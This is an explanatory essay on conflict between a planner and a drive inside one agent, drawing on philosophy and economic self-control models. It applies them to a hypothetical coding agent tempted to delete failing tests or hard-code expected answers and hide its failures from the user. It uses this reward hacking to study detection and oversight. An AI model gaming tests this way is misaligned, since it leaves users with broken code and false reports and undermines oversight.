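# Conflict between a planner and a drive inside one agent, and whether the agent stays under control

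## Planner, drive and two kinds of control

A divided agent is a human or artificial agent in which two parts, a planner and a drive, can favour different acts at the same time. The planner compares courses of action by their expected results and chooses one. The drive pushes towards one kind of result or act, whatever the planner has chosen. Philosophers have described people in this way since antiquity. Economists began building formal models of the division in the late 1970s, and researchers in AI alignment, who study how to make AI systems pursue what people intend, have since applied it to machines. The division matters to anyone who directs such an agent, because the agent can still do something else after its planner has accepted an instruction.

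In *An Economic Theory of Self-Control*, Shefrin and Thaler (1978) describe a man who orders more than he can eat whenever he goes to a restaurant, because he is hungry and smells the food from the kitchen. He knows he does this, and he would choose the right amount if he telephoned his order at three in the afternoon. His planner knows the right amount, but at the table it lacks authority, the power to make its decision settle what the agent does. Another of their diners prefers fish at three o'clock and meat at dinner time. He is not divided in the sense meant here, because he has changed his mind and nothing in him opposes his preference at either hour.

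Under these definitions, a habit can count as a drive, and so can a tendency that a neural network acquired in training, provided the tendency keeps pushing after the planner has settled on something else. A drive doesn't have to be an emotion, and it doesn't have to be unconscious, unintelligent or housed in its own organ or module. It may also push toward what the planner has chosen, as hunger usually does at lunchtime, and then the planner has nothing to restrain.

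### Self-control and outside control

Self-control is the planner's control over the drive, inside the agent. Outside control is people's ability to direct, correct and stop the agent. An embezzler who keeps to a careful scheme for ten years, never boasting or spending conspicuously, has excellent self-control, but his employer has hardly any control over him. Ulysses, an example Shefrin and Thaler take from the economist Robert Strotz, is the opposite case. Before his ship reached the Sirens, he ordered his crew to bind him and to tighten the ropes if he begged for release. Once he could hear the song, his planner had no authority left, but the crew kept him restrained.

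An agent can have self-control without being under human control, or the reverse. Self-control depends only on which part of the agent prevails, not on what the planner aims at. If an AI system's planner has aims that people did not intend, more self-control makes the system better at reaching them. People can also keep a working off switch for an agent whose drive wins every time.

The two kinds of control are related, though, because most everyday direction, such as giving an instruction or explaining a reason, works through the planner and so weakens when the planner's authority does. Shefrin and Thaler compare the planner with a bank owner who hires an employee to approve loans. The employee judges borrowers as well as the owner does, but he doesn't keep the profits and may grow careless or dishonest. The owner may therefore do better to replace personal interviews with a mechanical credit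 score. In an AI system with a planner and a drive, the planner also has an employer, the people it works for. What they want has to reach the planner, and the planner then has to get the agent to act on it, and either step can fail.

Outside control can also shrink because of what a task demands, whether or not the agent is internally divided. In *Agency in Humans and AI* (2025), the computer scientist Joyce Chai and the philosopher Peter Railton point out that a driverless taxi must work out its own route and avoid accidents faster than anyone could consult a human controller. They conclude that this kind of autonomy reduces human control or oversight. They argue this from the demands of the task, not from a measurement.

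### A short history of the division

In Plato's *Phaedrus* (trans. Harold North Fowler, 1914), Socrates divides the soul into a charioteer and two horses. The horses do all the pulling, so the charioteer cannot move without them. The white horse obeys spoken commands without the whip, while the dark one is deaf and hardly obeys whip or spurs. At the sight of the beloved, the dark horse springs forward and drags the others with it, and the charioteer hauls on the reins until both horses are down on their haunches. The dark horse submits only after this has happened many times. Plato also describes less disciplined lives, in which the unruly horses catch the soul off guard when it has been drinking or is careless.

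The economic version began with a puzzle about saving. For many years people joined Christmas clubs, which locked up their money until December and paid no interest, even though standard theory held that consumers cannot gain by narrowing their own choices. *An Economic Theory of Self-Control*, which Thaler and Shefrin drafted in 1978 and published in 1981, splits the consumer into a planner, who cares about a whole lifetime, and a doer, who cares only about the present. In the 1978 draft, the doer decides how much to spend in each period. An unrestrained doer would borrow against all future income and spend it at once, so the planner has to change the doer's options or incentives. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2017), in its scientific background to Richard Thaler's Nobel prize, says the difficulty lies in carrying out the best plan, which people may fail to do even when they can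 compute it.

Many models of two selves followed. *A Review of Economic Dual-Self Modelling* (Embrey, 2019) sorts them by what determines which self prevails. In some, including the planner-doer model, it depends on the type of decision the person faces. In others, a higher-level calculation chooses between the selves, or the selves play a strategic game in which each has private information. A last group assigns each self a probability of prevailing. Embrey finds that these approaches have quite different implications, so economics offers several possible answers to this question but no agreed one.

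Psychologists meanwhile developed dual-process theories, which separate fast, automatic thinking from slow, effortful deliberation. Daniel Kahneman popularised these as System 1 and System 2. Shefrin (2025), in *Changing Utility Functions and Two-System Economic Models*, matches the doer with System 1 and the planner with System 2. The match is imperfect, because a practised driver brakes automatically as part of her plan to get home alive, and a drinker may deliberate carefully about where to hide a bottle so that he can keep drinking.

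The evidence for two separate systems is also weaker than their fame suggests. According to *Emotion Beyond Bias*, careful recent versions of the theory distinguish processes by whether they use working memory, the information a person holds in mind while thinking, and no longer equate one type with emotion and the other with reason. *Cognitive Reflection Enhances Rationality Without Changing the Underlying Cognitive Processes* reviews the suggestion that the processes differ only in degree and that a single process could explain the findings. *Old Wine in a New Bottle* describes a brain-imaging study in which intuitive and deliberate judgements of emotional faces activated common networks. None of this refutes the division into planner and drive, which needs only two tendencies that can favour different acts at once, but it does mean that nobody should treat the division as a description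 of how the brain is organised.

Alignment researchers instead asked which part's goals count as the agent's own. Wei Dai, in *A Master-Slave Model of Human Preferences* (2009), imagines a toy agent with a hidden part that pursues health, sex, status and power, and a conscious part that controls every action. The hidden part steers the conscious one through pleasure and pain and can rewrite its goals. Dai asks whose preferences a machine should extract to serve this agent. Dai says the model ignores akrasia, which is acting knowingly and freely against one's judgement of what is best.

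Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, proposes a more detailed mechanism in *new version of intro to brain like agi safety*. He argues that the human brain runs a form of model-based reinforcement learning, and that all human desires come directly or indirectly from a reward function made up of innate drives. Both proposals are theoretical, and Byrnes's relies on some machine learning terms that need explaining.

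### Reward, policies and two ways of choosing

In reinforcement learning, a system learns from the consequences of its actions. *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?* gives the standard description, which includes a set of states the system can be in and a set of actions available in each state. A function T describes the state an action leads to, and a function R describes the reward that follows. Reward is a number that training makes the system better at obtaining, and the mathematics does not imply that the system feels pleasure. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, and training changes the policy to increase long-run reward. The value of an action *a* in a state *s*, written Q(*s*, *a*), is the total future reward the system can expect after taking that action.

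A model-based system chooses by foreseen results. It learns its own estimates of T and R, here written T′ and R′, and computes values from them. Suppose it has learned that action 1 in state 3 leads to state 4 with a probability of 0.4, and that arriving in state 4 brings a reward of 10. If every other outcome brings nothing and the task ends there, the value of action 1 is 0.4 × 10 = 4. Where more choices follow, the system adds the value of the best next action and sums over all the states *s*′ that might come next:

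Q(*s*, *a*) = Σ T′(*a*, *s*, *s*′) × [R′(*s*′) + the highest Q available in *s*′]

A model-free system makes no forecast. It stores one number for each action, the average reward that the action has brought so far, and tends to pick actions with high numbers. Suppose state 4 stops giving a reward. A model-based system that learns of the change recomputes the value of action 1 as zero before it acts again. A model-free system has to discover the change by acting, and its stored number adjusts slowly. After twenty trials with an average reward of 4, one trial with no reward lowers the average only to about 3.8. *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind* describes the trade-off between looking up a stored value, which takes little computation but adapts badly, and searching through possible futures, which takes a lot of computation but is flexible.

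The change can also come from inside the animal. *Goals and Habits in the Brain* notes that water is worth more to a thirsty animal. *How Sequential Interactive Processing Within Frontostriatal Loops Supports a Continuum* points out that a stored value for food does not fall merely because the animal has eaten, though its larger argument is that habit and control lie on a continuum.

Model-based choice is close to what a planner does. An out-of-date stored value is one way for an agent to have a drive, because the agent is still drawn to an act even though the result it foresees is now worthless. In the standard set-up, however, model-based choice and stored values both estimate the same reward, so they disagree only while one of them is out of date or miscalculated. Other drives push the agent towards results of their own, and more experience would not bring them into line with the planner.

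### Language models as agents

A language model is a neural network that has learned, from a very large body of text, to predict the next word or piece of a word. Its policy is the probability it gives each possible next piece, given the text so far. Developers then train it further, often with reward. For programming tasks, the reward may depend on whether the code passes automatic tests. Many models write out intermediate steps before they answer or act. This written reasoning becomes part of the text the model continues from, so it can change what comes next. It is useful but incomplete evidence of how the model arrived at an act, because much of the computation takes place in the network's internal numbers and never appears as words.

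Developers turn a language model into an agent by putting it in a loop with tools. A surrounding program gives the model a task, carries out the actions the model writes, such as editing a file or running a command, and returns the results as text. Chai and Railton treat agency as a matter of degree along seven dimensions, including planning, learning from outcomes and autonomy. They observe that people still set most of the goals of current AI agents, as when an engineer gives a coding agent a task, while the agents are free to form sub-goals and carry out plans. But they see nothing in the general idea of agency that would prevent AI agents from revising their final goals too, since natural agents do.

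In such an agent, the same network writes the reasoning and the command that follows it. The planner and the drive, where they exist, are tendencies of that network rather than separate components. Experiments are needed to find out whether a particular model has them.

### A coding agent with a pull towards passing tests

The example throughout is a hypothetical coding agent. A user asks it to repair a billing program that miscalculates discounts and so fails three of its twenty tests. The user wants the agent to find and correct the fault, or to report that it could not. But in training, the agent was rewarded whenever the tests passed, and the checks did not always catch tricks such as deleting a failing test or writing the expected answers into the program. Training therefore left the agent with a pull towards making the tests pass by any means. The agent does not represent any actual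 product, and its behaviour here is not evidence about real systems.

The agent's planner foresees that a trick would leave customers with wrong bills and the user with a false report, so it chooses the repair. After four attempts fail, the drive favours deleting the three tests, which would take one command. If the planner has authority, the agent's next command continues the repair, or the agent admits that it is stuck. Otherwise, its written reasoning may set out the honest plan and its next command may delete the tests anyway.

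The user can read each edit before accepting it, lock the test files or stop the run, and the developers can retrain the model. Locking the files would block the deletion without giving the planner more authority, but the agent could still write the expected answers into the program. Giving the planner complete authority would not help the user much if the planner itself had decided to hide the failed attempts. When the planner and the drive disagree about the next command, what determines which command the agent issues, and can people still steer the agent?

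## When a clash inside an agent is a conflict between two parts

Suppose the coding agent has just deleted the three failing tests. This could have happened in several ways, most of which involve no drive. The agent may have meant to remove a temporary file and written the wrong name, which is a slip. It may have wrongly believed that the tests belonged to an old version of the program, which is ignorance. Or its planner may have reconsidered after the fourth failed attempt and concluded that deletion was best, which is a change of mind, like the diner's switch from fish to meat.

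Random error in a language model is easy to mistake for conflict, because the model samples its text from a range of probable outputs. *Position* (Perrier and Bennett, 2025) notes that repeating the same prompt can produce contradictory outputs, and that a small change of wording can change the result a lot. If the agent's reasoning favours the repair in a single run but its next command deletes the tests, the mismatch may therefore be random. Repeated runs help to tell error from conflict. If the agent's stray commands have nothing in common, such as renaming a harmless file in one run and reformatting a page in another, they have no particular drive behind them. If nearly all of them make the tests pass, something is probably driving the agent toward that result.

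A trade-off inside one set of preferences is harder to rule out. Someone choosing between a cheap flat far from work and an expensive one nearby wants both low rent and a short journey, and she may regret whichever she gives up. But her planner has weighed both wishes, and once she signs the lease, neither pushes her to do anything else. Her choices alone may not show whether she has one set of preferences or two parts, since economists have proved that in some models both can produce the same behaviour.

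### Three tests for conflict

Three tests narrow the possible explanations for a clash. They follow from the definitions of planner and drive, not from an experiment. The persistence test checks whether the push continues after the planner has decided. The substitution test blocks the favoured act and checks whether the agent tries another route to the same result. The authority test strengthens the planner's control over action, without changing its aims or information, and checks whether the agent acts differently. If the planner is already winning, the authority test has to weaken it instead.

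A change of mind fails the persistence test, because nothing still pushes against the new decision. Ignorance and trade-offs fail the authority test, because a stronger planner with the same beliefs and weights would do the same thing. Substitution mainly shows how flexible a drive is. It is not necessary for conflict, since a drive may push towards only one kind of act, and it is not sufficient, since any ordinary preference also leads people to look for new means.

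The philosopher Chandra Sripada gives an example of each of the other two tests in *How is Willpower Possible?* (2012). He calls emotions recalcitrant, meaning that the desires they produce usually last after the person has judged that acting on them is wrong. He also imagines a dieter, Sally, who resists a slice of key lime pie on Monday. On Tuesday her craving and her wish to diet are just as strong, but someone has slipped her a pill that weakens the brain circuits she uses to suppress cravings, and she eats the pie. Only her power of control differs between the two days, so this is the authority test in reverse. Because it is a thought experiment, it cannot show that such a pill is possible.

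A knee-jerk reflex does badly on these tests. The leg kicks at every tap, but holding it down produces no substitute act, and a firmer decision to keep it still hardly changes the kick. The reflex interrupts the planner without competing with it. The pull of a moving object on a person's gaze comes closer to conflict. *The atoms of self-control* (Sripada, 2020) describes a laboratory task in which people have to look away from a moving cross. After hundreds of trials, they still feel pulled towards it and have to override the pull every time. Each pull lasts a fraction of a second, and overriding it produces no new strategy, but the pull persists across trials and control changes the outcome, so it counts as a very small drive.

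A slip of the tongue usually fails the persistence test. The speaker says "left", hears the mistake and says "right", and nothing keeps pushing him back towards "left". But if a man calls his second wife by his first wife's name for months, despite resolving to stop, his habit does persist, and he may avoid the mistake by speaking slowly. The same words can come from a slip on one occasion and from a drive on another, so one utterance is seldom enough to tell which it was.

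Sally passes all three tests if she still wants the pie after deciding against it, asks to taste a friend's slice when the waiter takes the dessert cart away, and eats or abstains depending on how well she can control herself. The compulsive checker is a less clear case. He has locked his front door and judges further checking pointless, but he goes back five times to try the handle, and once on the train he phones a neighbour to ask her to look. Exposure therapy, in which patients face what they fear without retreating, is a poor authority test because it aims to reduce the fear itself, so a patient who stops checking may have a weaker drive without a stronger planner. The checker may also half believe the door is open. In that case his planner may favour checking, and any conflict lies in believing against his own assessment of the evidence, which philosophers call epistemic akrasia.

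The coding agent allows cleaner tests, because developers can copy it at the moment of decision. To test persistence, they could start many runs just after its written reasoning has settled on the repair and count how often it tampers with the tests anyway. To test substitution, they could lock the test files and see whether it writes the expected answers into the program. To test authority, they could make it restate its decision before each command. Perrier and Bennett's point about wording applies here. Any added text might change the behaviour, so developers should give other copies an irrelevant passage of the same length. If only the restatement reduces the tampering, the planner's decision is probably causing the reduction. Developers would need similar controls before calling a model divided because it swings between two answers in its reasoning, a pattern AI developers have called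 answer thrashing.

### Akrasia, and why it seems impossible

The compulsive checker may be in conflict without being akratic, because akrasia requires acting freely and his compulsion may leave him unable to do otherwise. Sally is the standard case of akrasia if she eats the pie knowing that she shouldn't, when she could have refused it.

The philosopher Donald Davidson explained in 1970 why such cases are puzzling. It seems true that someone who judges one act better than another wants to do the better one more. It also seems true that if she wants to do one act more than another, and believes she is free to do either, she will do the one she wants more if she does either intentionally. Together these claims imply that nobody freely and intentionally does what she judges to be worse, yet people seem to do so every day.

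Davidson kept all three claims by distinguishing two kinds of judgement. Sally makes a conditional judgement that, given all the reasons she has considered, refusing the pie is better. She also judges unconditionally that eating the pie is better, and she acts on that. The two judgements do not contradict each other, but she is irrational because she ought to have based her unconditional judgement on everything she knew. A drawback of this solution is that it rules out a person who judges unconditionally that the pie is the worse choice and eats it anyway, which is how many people would describe their own lapses.

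An agent can also fail while acting on its present judgement. According to Sripada, the philosopher Richard Holton separates akrasia from weakness of will, which he understands as acting against one's resolutions. If Sally resolved at noon to skip dessert but too readily persuaded herself, as the cart approached, that one slice would do no harm, she would be weak-willed in Holton's sense but not akratic. The persistence test alone could miss this, because it starts from the planner's decision, which the craving has helped to change. An observer would also have to ask what changed her mind.

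### How anyone holds back at the moment of temptation

Successful resistance is puzzling too. Sripada sets the puzzle up for synchronic self-control, which a person exercises over a desire while that desire is active. Telephoning a dinner order at three in the afternoon doesn't count, because it deals with the temptation in advance. The puzzle needs three premises:

1. If a person most desires to do something, and believes herself free to do it, she will do it if she does anything intentionally.
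2. When the dessert cart arrives, Sally most desires to eat the pie.
3. At that same moment, she intentionally holds back.

The first two premises imply that Sally eats the pie if she does anything intentionally, which contradicts the third. Dropping the second premise seems to make willpower unnecessary, because if Sally's desire to diet is her strongest, she will follow it anyway. *The Willpower Paradox* raises the same problem in psychology, where researchers commonly assume that people need self-control exactly when a short-term desire is stronger than their long-term goals.

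Smith and Kennett (2009, first published 1996), in *Frog and Toad Lose Control*, start from a children's story in which Frog declares that he and Toad need will power while he reaches for another cookie. They reject the third premise. On their view, Frog cannot intentionally resist what he most wants to do, but he may find himself thinking of the cookies as lumps of fat curdling in his stomach, and this thought may weaken his desire. He does not summon the thought, which comes to him by nature or through a habit he trained earlier. His self-control consists in having such thoughts at the right time, and it isn't an action.

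Sripada doubts that all self-control works like this, though some surely does. Willpower feels like effort, and people choose when to exert it. He cites several dozen brain-imaging studies in which participants saw frightening or disgusting pictures and dampened their reactions only on trials where a cue told them to. Because the cue came moments before the picture, he concludes that they regulated their emotions intentionally. The studies are good evidence that people can do this on purpose, but weaker evidence that they can do it against their strongest desire, since participants may have had no strong wish to keep feeling disgusted.

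Mele (1998) also holds that Smith and Kennett underestimate what people can do. In his main example, Ian is watching golf on television when he judges that he should be painting the shed. He most wants to keep watching, but he can talk to himself while he watches, so he tells himself to get up. His wish to give the command only has to be stronger than his wish to keep quiet, and it may be if he is picturing his wife's surprise at the painted shed. The command then changes the balance of his desires, and he turns off the set. Mele allows that a self-command could also work before a person has begun to give in. A driver about to turn left can stop when a dog runs into the road, and telling oneself "Stop!" might work as quickly.

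Sripada thinks that people can do more than this. He imagines Mike, who is terrified of dogs, sitting on his boss's sofa while a large Labrador paws at his legs. For several minutes Mike's strongest desire is to flee, but he deliberately stays put throughout. To explain this, Sripada divides motivation into a deliberative system and an emotional one. Only the deliberative system can start an exercise of willpower, and only desires within that system count for or against starting it. Mike's fear belongs to the emotional system, so it can make the effort fail but doesn't count against starting it.

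Sripada explains how the weaker desire can win with the example of a man who wants to raise a heavy load and presses the button on a forklift. The forklift does the lifting, so his desire only has to be strong enough to make him press the button. In the same way, a fairly weak desire to stay seated can start a regulating process that is strong enough to block the fear. The first premise is therefore true only of contests decided by the strength of the desires alone.

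The evidence for this last step is disputed. Sripada cites the exposure therapy of Paul, who is afraid of heights. Paul's distress reaches about 70 to 80 on a scale of 100 for most of each hour-long session, and after a dozen sessions he climbs down the fire escape of a twenty-storey building in a harness. Sripada infers that Paul most wants to withdraw the whole time. Mele replies that the scale measures how bad Paul feels, which may differ from how strongly he is inclined to act. Therapy has also changed Paul, who once refused a job because the office had a glass elevator. If desires had exact strengths, Paul could make the same climb and report the same distress whether the balance was 51 to 49 for climbing or 51 to 49 against it. Mele is right about this, and the case doesn't decide between them.

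Sripada and Mele also disagree about whether willpower always serves a person's better judgement. Sripada thinks it does, and he finds it absurd that a man might fight his wish to diet by ordering himself to eat the cake. Mele's counterexample is Bruce, a boy who judges that he shouldn't join his friends in a burglary but masters his fear and picks the lock anyway. Koi (2026), in *Value-deflationist self-control*, also defends an account on which people can exercise self-control against their better judgement. If Bruce's effort is real self-control, the deliberative system is not the only one that can use it, contrary to Sripada's account. In a discussion introduced by The Brains Blog's *Empirically-Informed Approaches to Weakness of Will*, Zina Ward warns that a view that divides the mind "is only as solid as the partitions it relies on." *Is Synchronic Self-Control Possible?* (2020) goes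 further, drawing on computational models and neuroscience to conclude that nobody can overcome their strongest desire while it is the strongest.

We can apply the three tests without settling this dispute. Sally's craving can persist, and more control can change what she does, whether control blocks a desire that remains stronger or shifts the balance between two desires. Passing the tests is evidence that a planner and a drive are in conflict, but not that the mind is divided into two completely separate parts.

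### Combat or constitution

If Sally's craving wins, did Sally eat the pie, or did something in her make her eat it? *Self-Constitution in the Ethics of Plato and Kant* (Korsgaard, 2008) contrasts two pictures of the soul that suggest different answers. In the Combat Model, which Korsgaard attributes to David Hume, reason and passion are independent sources of motivation that struggle for control. In the Constitutional Model, which she finds in Plato and Immanuel Kant, they have different roles in producing a single action, as different offices do in governing a city.

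On the combat picture, it is hard to say what the agent is. If Sally is the place where the two forces fight, the stronger force determines what happens, and it is unclear what she contributes. If she is her reason, eating the pie is something that happens to her, and she could hardly be to blame for it. Korsgaard argues that a movement counts as a person's action only when it comes from the person as a whole, and that the constitutional picture explains how this is possible.

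A passage from Korsgaard's book *Self-Constitution*, which the forum user NonZeroSum posted as *Kant and the Constitutional Model (Christine Korsgaard)*, describes how a person decides whether to act on an inclination. The inclination proposes an action, such as eating a pie for the pleasure of it. Reason then decides whether to act on the proposal, and for Kant the test is whether the person could will that everyone act on the same principle. The person identifies with her constitution, which gives reason the right to decide for the good of the whole, and she is not identical with either reason or inclination. Similarly, officials in Kant's ideal republic act as delegates under a constitution, and no individual or majority rules in their own name. On this view, the planner may not eliminate the drives. Kant came to hold that natural inclinations are good in themselves and that trying to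 root them out would be harmful.

Korsgaard's view explains well why restraint can be Sally's own act, but it makes her lapses harder to describe. If a full action has to come from her whole constitution, eating the pie against her own decision seems to be a defective action, although most people would still hold her responsible for it. Sripada proposes a looser standard, under which something produced by one part of the mind can belong to the whole person. When a selfish man forgets his wife's birthday, only part of his mind has failed, but people attribute the forgetting to him because it reflects what he cares about. This standard would cover Sally's restraint and perhaps her lapse.

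Authority also means different things in the two models. In the constitutional model, reason has a right to decide, and it keeps that right even when a craving wins. The authority test measures only power. If a coding agent failed to carry out its planner's decision, that would not show that the planner was entitled to rule, or that the network contains anything like a constitution.

### Whether a drive is an agent

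The psychiatrist Scott Alexander argues that an urge is a tendency that certain situations set off, not a preference about how the world should be. He therefore rejects the idea, which talk of combat and proposals can suggest, that a drive is like a second person. When he is on a diet and sees a cookie, he feels an urge to eat it. But if there were only a red button that put a cookie straight into his stomach, he would have no urge to press it, and he would gladly press a green button that removed the urge. By contrast, a boy who wants to be an astronaut would press a button that made him one and avoid a button that took away the wish. Alexander compares bargaining with an urge to bargaining with a wildfire. Fire crews burn off some undergrowth in advance because they understand how fires grow, not because they want to be fair to the fire.

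The comparison with a wildfire fits the gaze that drifts towards a moving cross, but it fits other drives less well. Someone who craves heroin will invent new ways of getting it when the usual supplier disappears, something a wildfire can't do. The green button is also a doubtful test, because the planner imagines pressing it, and some drives seem to make their own removal harder. One self-described procrastinator reported avoiding techniques against procrastination for fear that they might work. This is only an anecdote, but it shows why someone willing to press an imaginary button might not accept a real cure.

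A drive can appear cunning without making plans. Sripada argues that emotions and cravings influence people through many brief pulls on attention, memory and thought. In his example, a man's boss humiliates him at a meeting. Back at his desk, the man keeps noticing his colleagues' voices and replaying the scene, and telling the boss off begins to look deeply satisfying. None of these pulls needs to contain a strategy, but together they change the perceptions, memories and thoughts that the man's planner uses, and he may devise a careful revenge.

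Some people who approach AI alignment from neuroscience hold that human "subagents" act in turn, not side by side. Goals compete for attention all the time, but careful planning needs most of the brain's higher areas to work together, so a person can plan for only one goal at a time. For example, a man who is trying to save money may order a pizza very quickly, before he can think about the price. On this view, the whole man briefly schemed to get the pizza, rather than one part of him outwitting another part that wanted to save. Defenders of the view admit that the neuroscientific evidence is indirect. Critics argue that self-deception is so common that a good deal of purposeful mental work must go on in the background. Neither side has produced a measurement that settles the question.

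A divided agent needs only one planner and a drive that keeps pushing while the planner decides. The man's wish for pizza could do that even if he can make only one plan at a time. The ingenuity seen in the substitution test may therefore be the agent's ordinary planning ability, working for a while towards the drive's result. Whether the drive can plan also affects how to deal with it. If it responds only to present cues and past rewards, a promise of cookies tomorrow in exchange for restraint today will achieve nothing, but moving the cookies out of sight may work very well.

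## How a planner restrains a drive, and at what cost

A dieter can restrict his own options by moving the cookies out of sight, or he can leave them on the table and rely on feeling guilty if he eats one. The planner-doer model includes both methods and shows why relying on guilt can leave him worse off. Later economists worked out how much worse off resisting a temptation makes an agent, and when the agent stops resisting.

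### One planner and many doers

Shefrin and Thaler model the drive as a series of doers, one for each period of a person's life, and each doer decides how much to spend in its period. Strotz's earlier model also had a series of selves, but no planner. Shefrin and Thaler add a single planner for the whole life, whose utility depends on how satisfied all the doers are. The planner therefore wants to spread the money over the periods, not to prevent pleasure.

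In Shefrin and Thaler's model, the planner can change the doer's incentives by raising a number, θ, which they suggest thinking of as guilt. More guilt makes each extra pound less enjoyable, so the doer stops spending sooner. But they assume that this guilt always takes away some of the pleasure in the pounds already spent, too. The planner can instead restrict the doer's options, for example by buying an annuity that pays a fixed sum each period, or by ruling out borrowing. A doer under a strict rule needs no guilt, so it fully enjoys what it spends.

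In an invented example, a man has £100 to last four weeks, and each week's doer gets a satisfaction of 2√*c* − θ*c* from spending *c* pounds, where θ is the level of guilt. Without guilt, the first doer spends the whole £100 and gets 20, leaving nothing for the other three. If the planner wants to spend £25 a week, it can set θ at 0.2, so that spending £25 gives the doer the most satisfaction. But the guilt reduces that satisfaction from 10 to 5. The last doer needs no guilt because only £25 is left, so the four weeks bring 5 + 5 + 5 + 10 = 25. A weekly allowance of £25 that he cannot exceed would bring 40 without guilt. Shefrin and Thaler compare this kind of shortfall, here 15, to the profit a firm loses because its employees don't share the owner's aims.

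Rules also have drawbacks. A fixed allowance can't adjust to an unexpected expense such as a broken boiler, and someone else usually has to enforce a strict rule. Shefrin and Thaler therefore expect people to mix rules with discretion, as a bank does when it decides applications with high or low credit scores by rule and leaves the middling ones to a loan officer.

A planner can restrain a drive through self-binding, which means removing or penalising options before the drive can act on them. A gambler removes an option by bringing only the cash he is willing to lose, and an alcoholic penalises one by taking a drug that makes him sick if he drinks. People also bring rewards forward. Some college basketball players who had signed professional contracts asked for a $10,000 bonus on graduation, because a degree would otherwise not benefit them until their playing careers ended.

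The coding agent's planner could bind itself by asking the user to lock the test files before work starts. It could also ask the user to review a log of every change to those files, but a drive that pushes only towards passing tests may not respond to the threat of a bad review. A lock works even on a drive that ignores penalties, as long as the drive cannot get round it.

### The price of resisting

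In Shefrin and Thaler's original model, the downside of the planner's control is guilt, but the model barely addresses temptation itself. *Unfinished business*, a later paper on the planner-doer framework, lists temptation among the topics that the 1981 article left to be modelled. Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, start from temptation and measure the harm it does by how people choose between menus.

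Their example is a woman deciding in the morning where to have lunch. She prefers a vegetarian dish to a hamburger, but she knows she will crave the hamburger at noon. If she would rather go to a restaurant that serves only the vegetarian dish than to one that serves both, the hamburger must tempt her. If she would also choose the restaurant with both over one that serves only hamburgers, she expects to resist the hamburger with some effort. A consumer without temptations would judge each menu by its best dish, so she would never gain from losing an option.

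Gul and Pesendorfer write *u*(*x*) for the value of an option *x* when nothing else is available, and *v*(*x*) for its pull at the moment of choice. In a divided agent, *u* is the planner's value and *v* is the strength of the drive. A menu *A* is then worth

U(*A*) = max [*u*(*x*) + *v*(*x*)] − max *v*(*y*)

where *x* and *y* range over the options on the menu. The agent picks the option with the highest sum of *u* and *v*. It pays a cost equal to the strongest pull on the menu minus the pull of the option it picked, so giving in to the strongest pull costs nothing.

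Suppose that for the coding agent an honest repair has *u* = 10 and *v* = 2, since a repair would also make the tests pass eventually, while tampering has *u* = 0 and *v* = 9. The repair has the higher total, 12 against 9, so the agent chooses it. Restraint costs 9 − 2 = 7, and the menu is worth 12 − 9 = 3. If the user blocks every form of tampering, the menu is worth 12 − 2 = 10. The planner would therefore give up anything worth less than 7, such as access to a faster tool, to have tampering blocked in advance. This measure of cost doesn't assume that the network feels any effort.

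As the pull of tampering rises from 9 to 11, the cost of restraint rises from 7 to 9, but the agent still repairs the program every time. A developer who only counted deleted tests would not notice the increase. Once the pull passes 12, the agent tampers and the cost of restraint falls to 0. The menu is then worth 0, and removing the tampering option would be worth the full 10, so an agent gains the most from self-binding when it cannot resist at all.

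The planner can use that advantage only if it knows in advance that it will lose to the drive. A coding agent that wrongly expected to stay honest would see no reason to ask for a lock. Embrey notes that most models of two selves give the deliberative self complete information about the other self, and agrees with earlier critics that this is "clearly unrealistic".

Gul and Pesendorfer also prove that the formula applies exactly when a person's ranking of menus meets four conditions. Three are natural extensions of the standard assumptions about choice under risk. The fourth, set betweenness, requires that two menus merged into one never rank above the better of the two or below the worse. This condition fails if temptations add up. If ten ways of cheating together tempted the coding agent more than the most tempting one would alone, the formula would understate how much worse off the agent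 is when all ten are available.

### When each effort makes the next one dearer

In this formula, every unit of resisted pull costs the same. Fudenberg and Levine (2006), in *A Dual Self Model of Impulse Control*, allow the cost per unit to rise. They describe a patient long-run self and a series of short-run selves who like the same things but ignore the future. In each period, the long-run self first decides how much control to exert. This control changes what the short-run self wants, at some cost to both, and the short-run self then acts. They prove that this game has the same outcome as a problem with one decision-maker, who maximises long-run benefit minus a cost of self-control.

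Control takes almost no effort when a decision affects only the future, because the short-run self is indifferent. For example, a man at the bank in the morning can easily decide how much cash to carry that evening. The model predicts that people will spend more of an unexpected gain if they receive it as cash than if it goes into their account, and that they will spend all of a small enough cash win.

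Outside restrictions can interfere with such arrangements. Some smokers buy single packs, although cartons are much cheaper, to keep few cigarettes in the house. Fudenberg and Levine point out that if a law let tobacco shops open only on the first day of each month, some of these smokers would stock up on cartons and smoke more. Others might smoke less or quit, so the overall effect is uncertain.

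A rising cost matters when an agent resists more than one pull at once. Suppose that resisting costs *d*²/10, where *d* is the gap between the strongest pull and the pull of the chosen option. The coding agent's gap of 7 then costs 4.9, which is less than the 10 that the planner would lose by tampering, so the agent makes the repair. Now suppose the agent is already resisting a separate pull of 6 towards ending a long session early. That alone costs 3.6, and resisting both pulls costs 13²/10 = 16.9. Refusing to tamper now adds 13.3, which is more than the 10 at stake, so the agent deletes the tests. At a constant cost of 1 per unit, refusing would still have added only 7, and the agent would have made the repair.

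The pull of tampering and the planner's aims are the same in both sessions. If restraint gets harder in this way for real agents, one that stays honest in a short, easy test may still cheat during a long, demanding job. The example shows how that could happen but is not evidence that it does.

The evidence that mental load weakens self-control comes from people. Fudenberg and Levine cite a 1999 experiment by Baba Shiv and Alexander Fedorikhin, in which participants chose between chocolate cake and fruit salad while holding a number in memory. Participants who had more to remember found the cake harder to resist, though the effect depended on whether participants saw the real desserts or photographs. Fudenberg and Levine suppose that remembering the number uses the same resource as self-control.

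The experiment comes close to a reversed authority test, because it burdens the planner without changing the desserts. But a participant who is busy rehearsing a number may never think about her health. Her planner would then have failed to form a judgement, rather than formed one and lost to the craving. Fudenberg and Levine also acknowledge that a constant cost per unit would fit the dessert results equally well, so the experiment is stronger evidence for an effect of load than for a rising cost.

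They propose other ways to tell a constant cost from a rising one. Suppose each person has only a one-in-ten chance of receiving the dessert she picks. If the cost is constant, the benefit of the fruit and the cost of resisting the cake both shrink to a tenth, so the same people should choose fruit. If the cost is rising, it shrinks by more than the benefit does, so more people should choose fruit.

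Adding a third option can also distinguish the two accounts. In an example that Fudenberg and Levine take from earlier work, someone chooses broccoli over frozen yogurt, but switches to the yogurt when ice cream is also available. The coding agent might behave similarly if it could make a partial repair, fixing one of the three faults and reporting that two tests still fail. In the table, the cost is *d*²/10 and the pull of tampering rises to 11.

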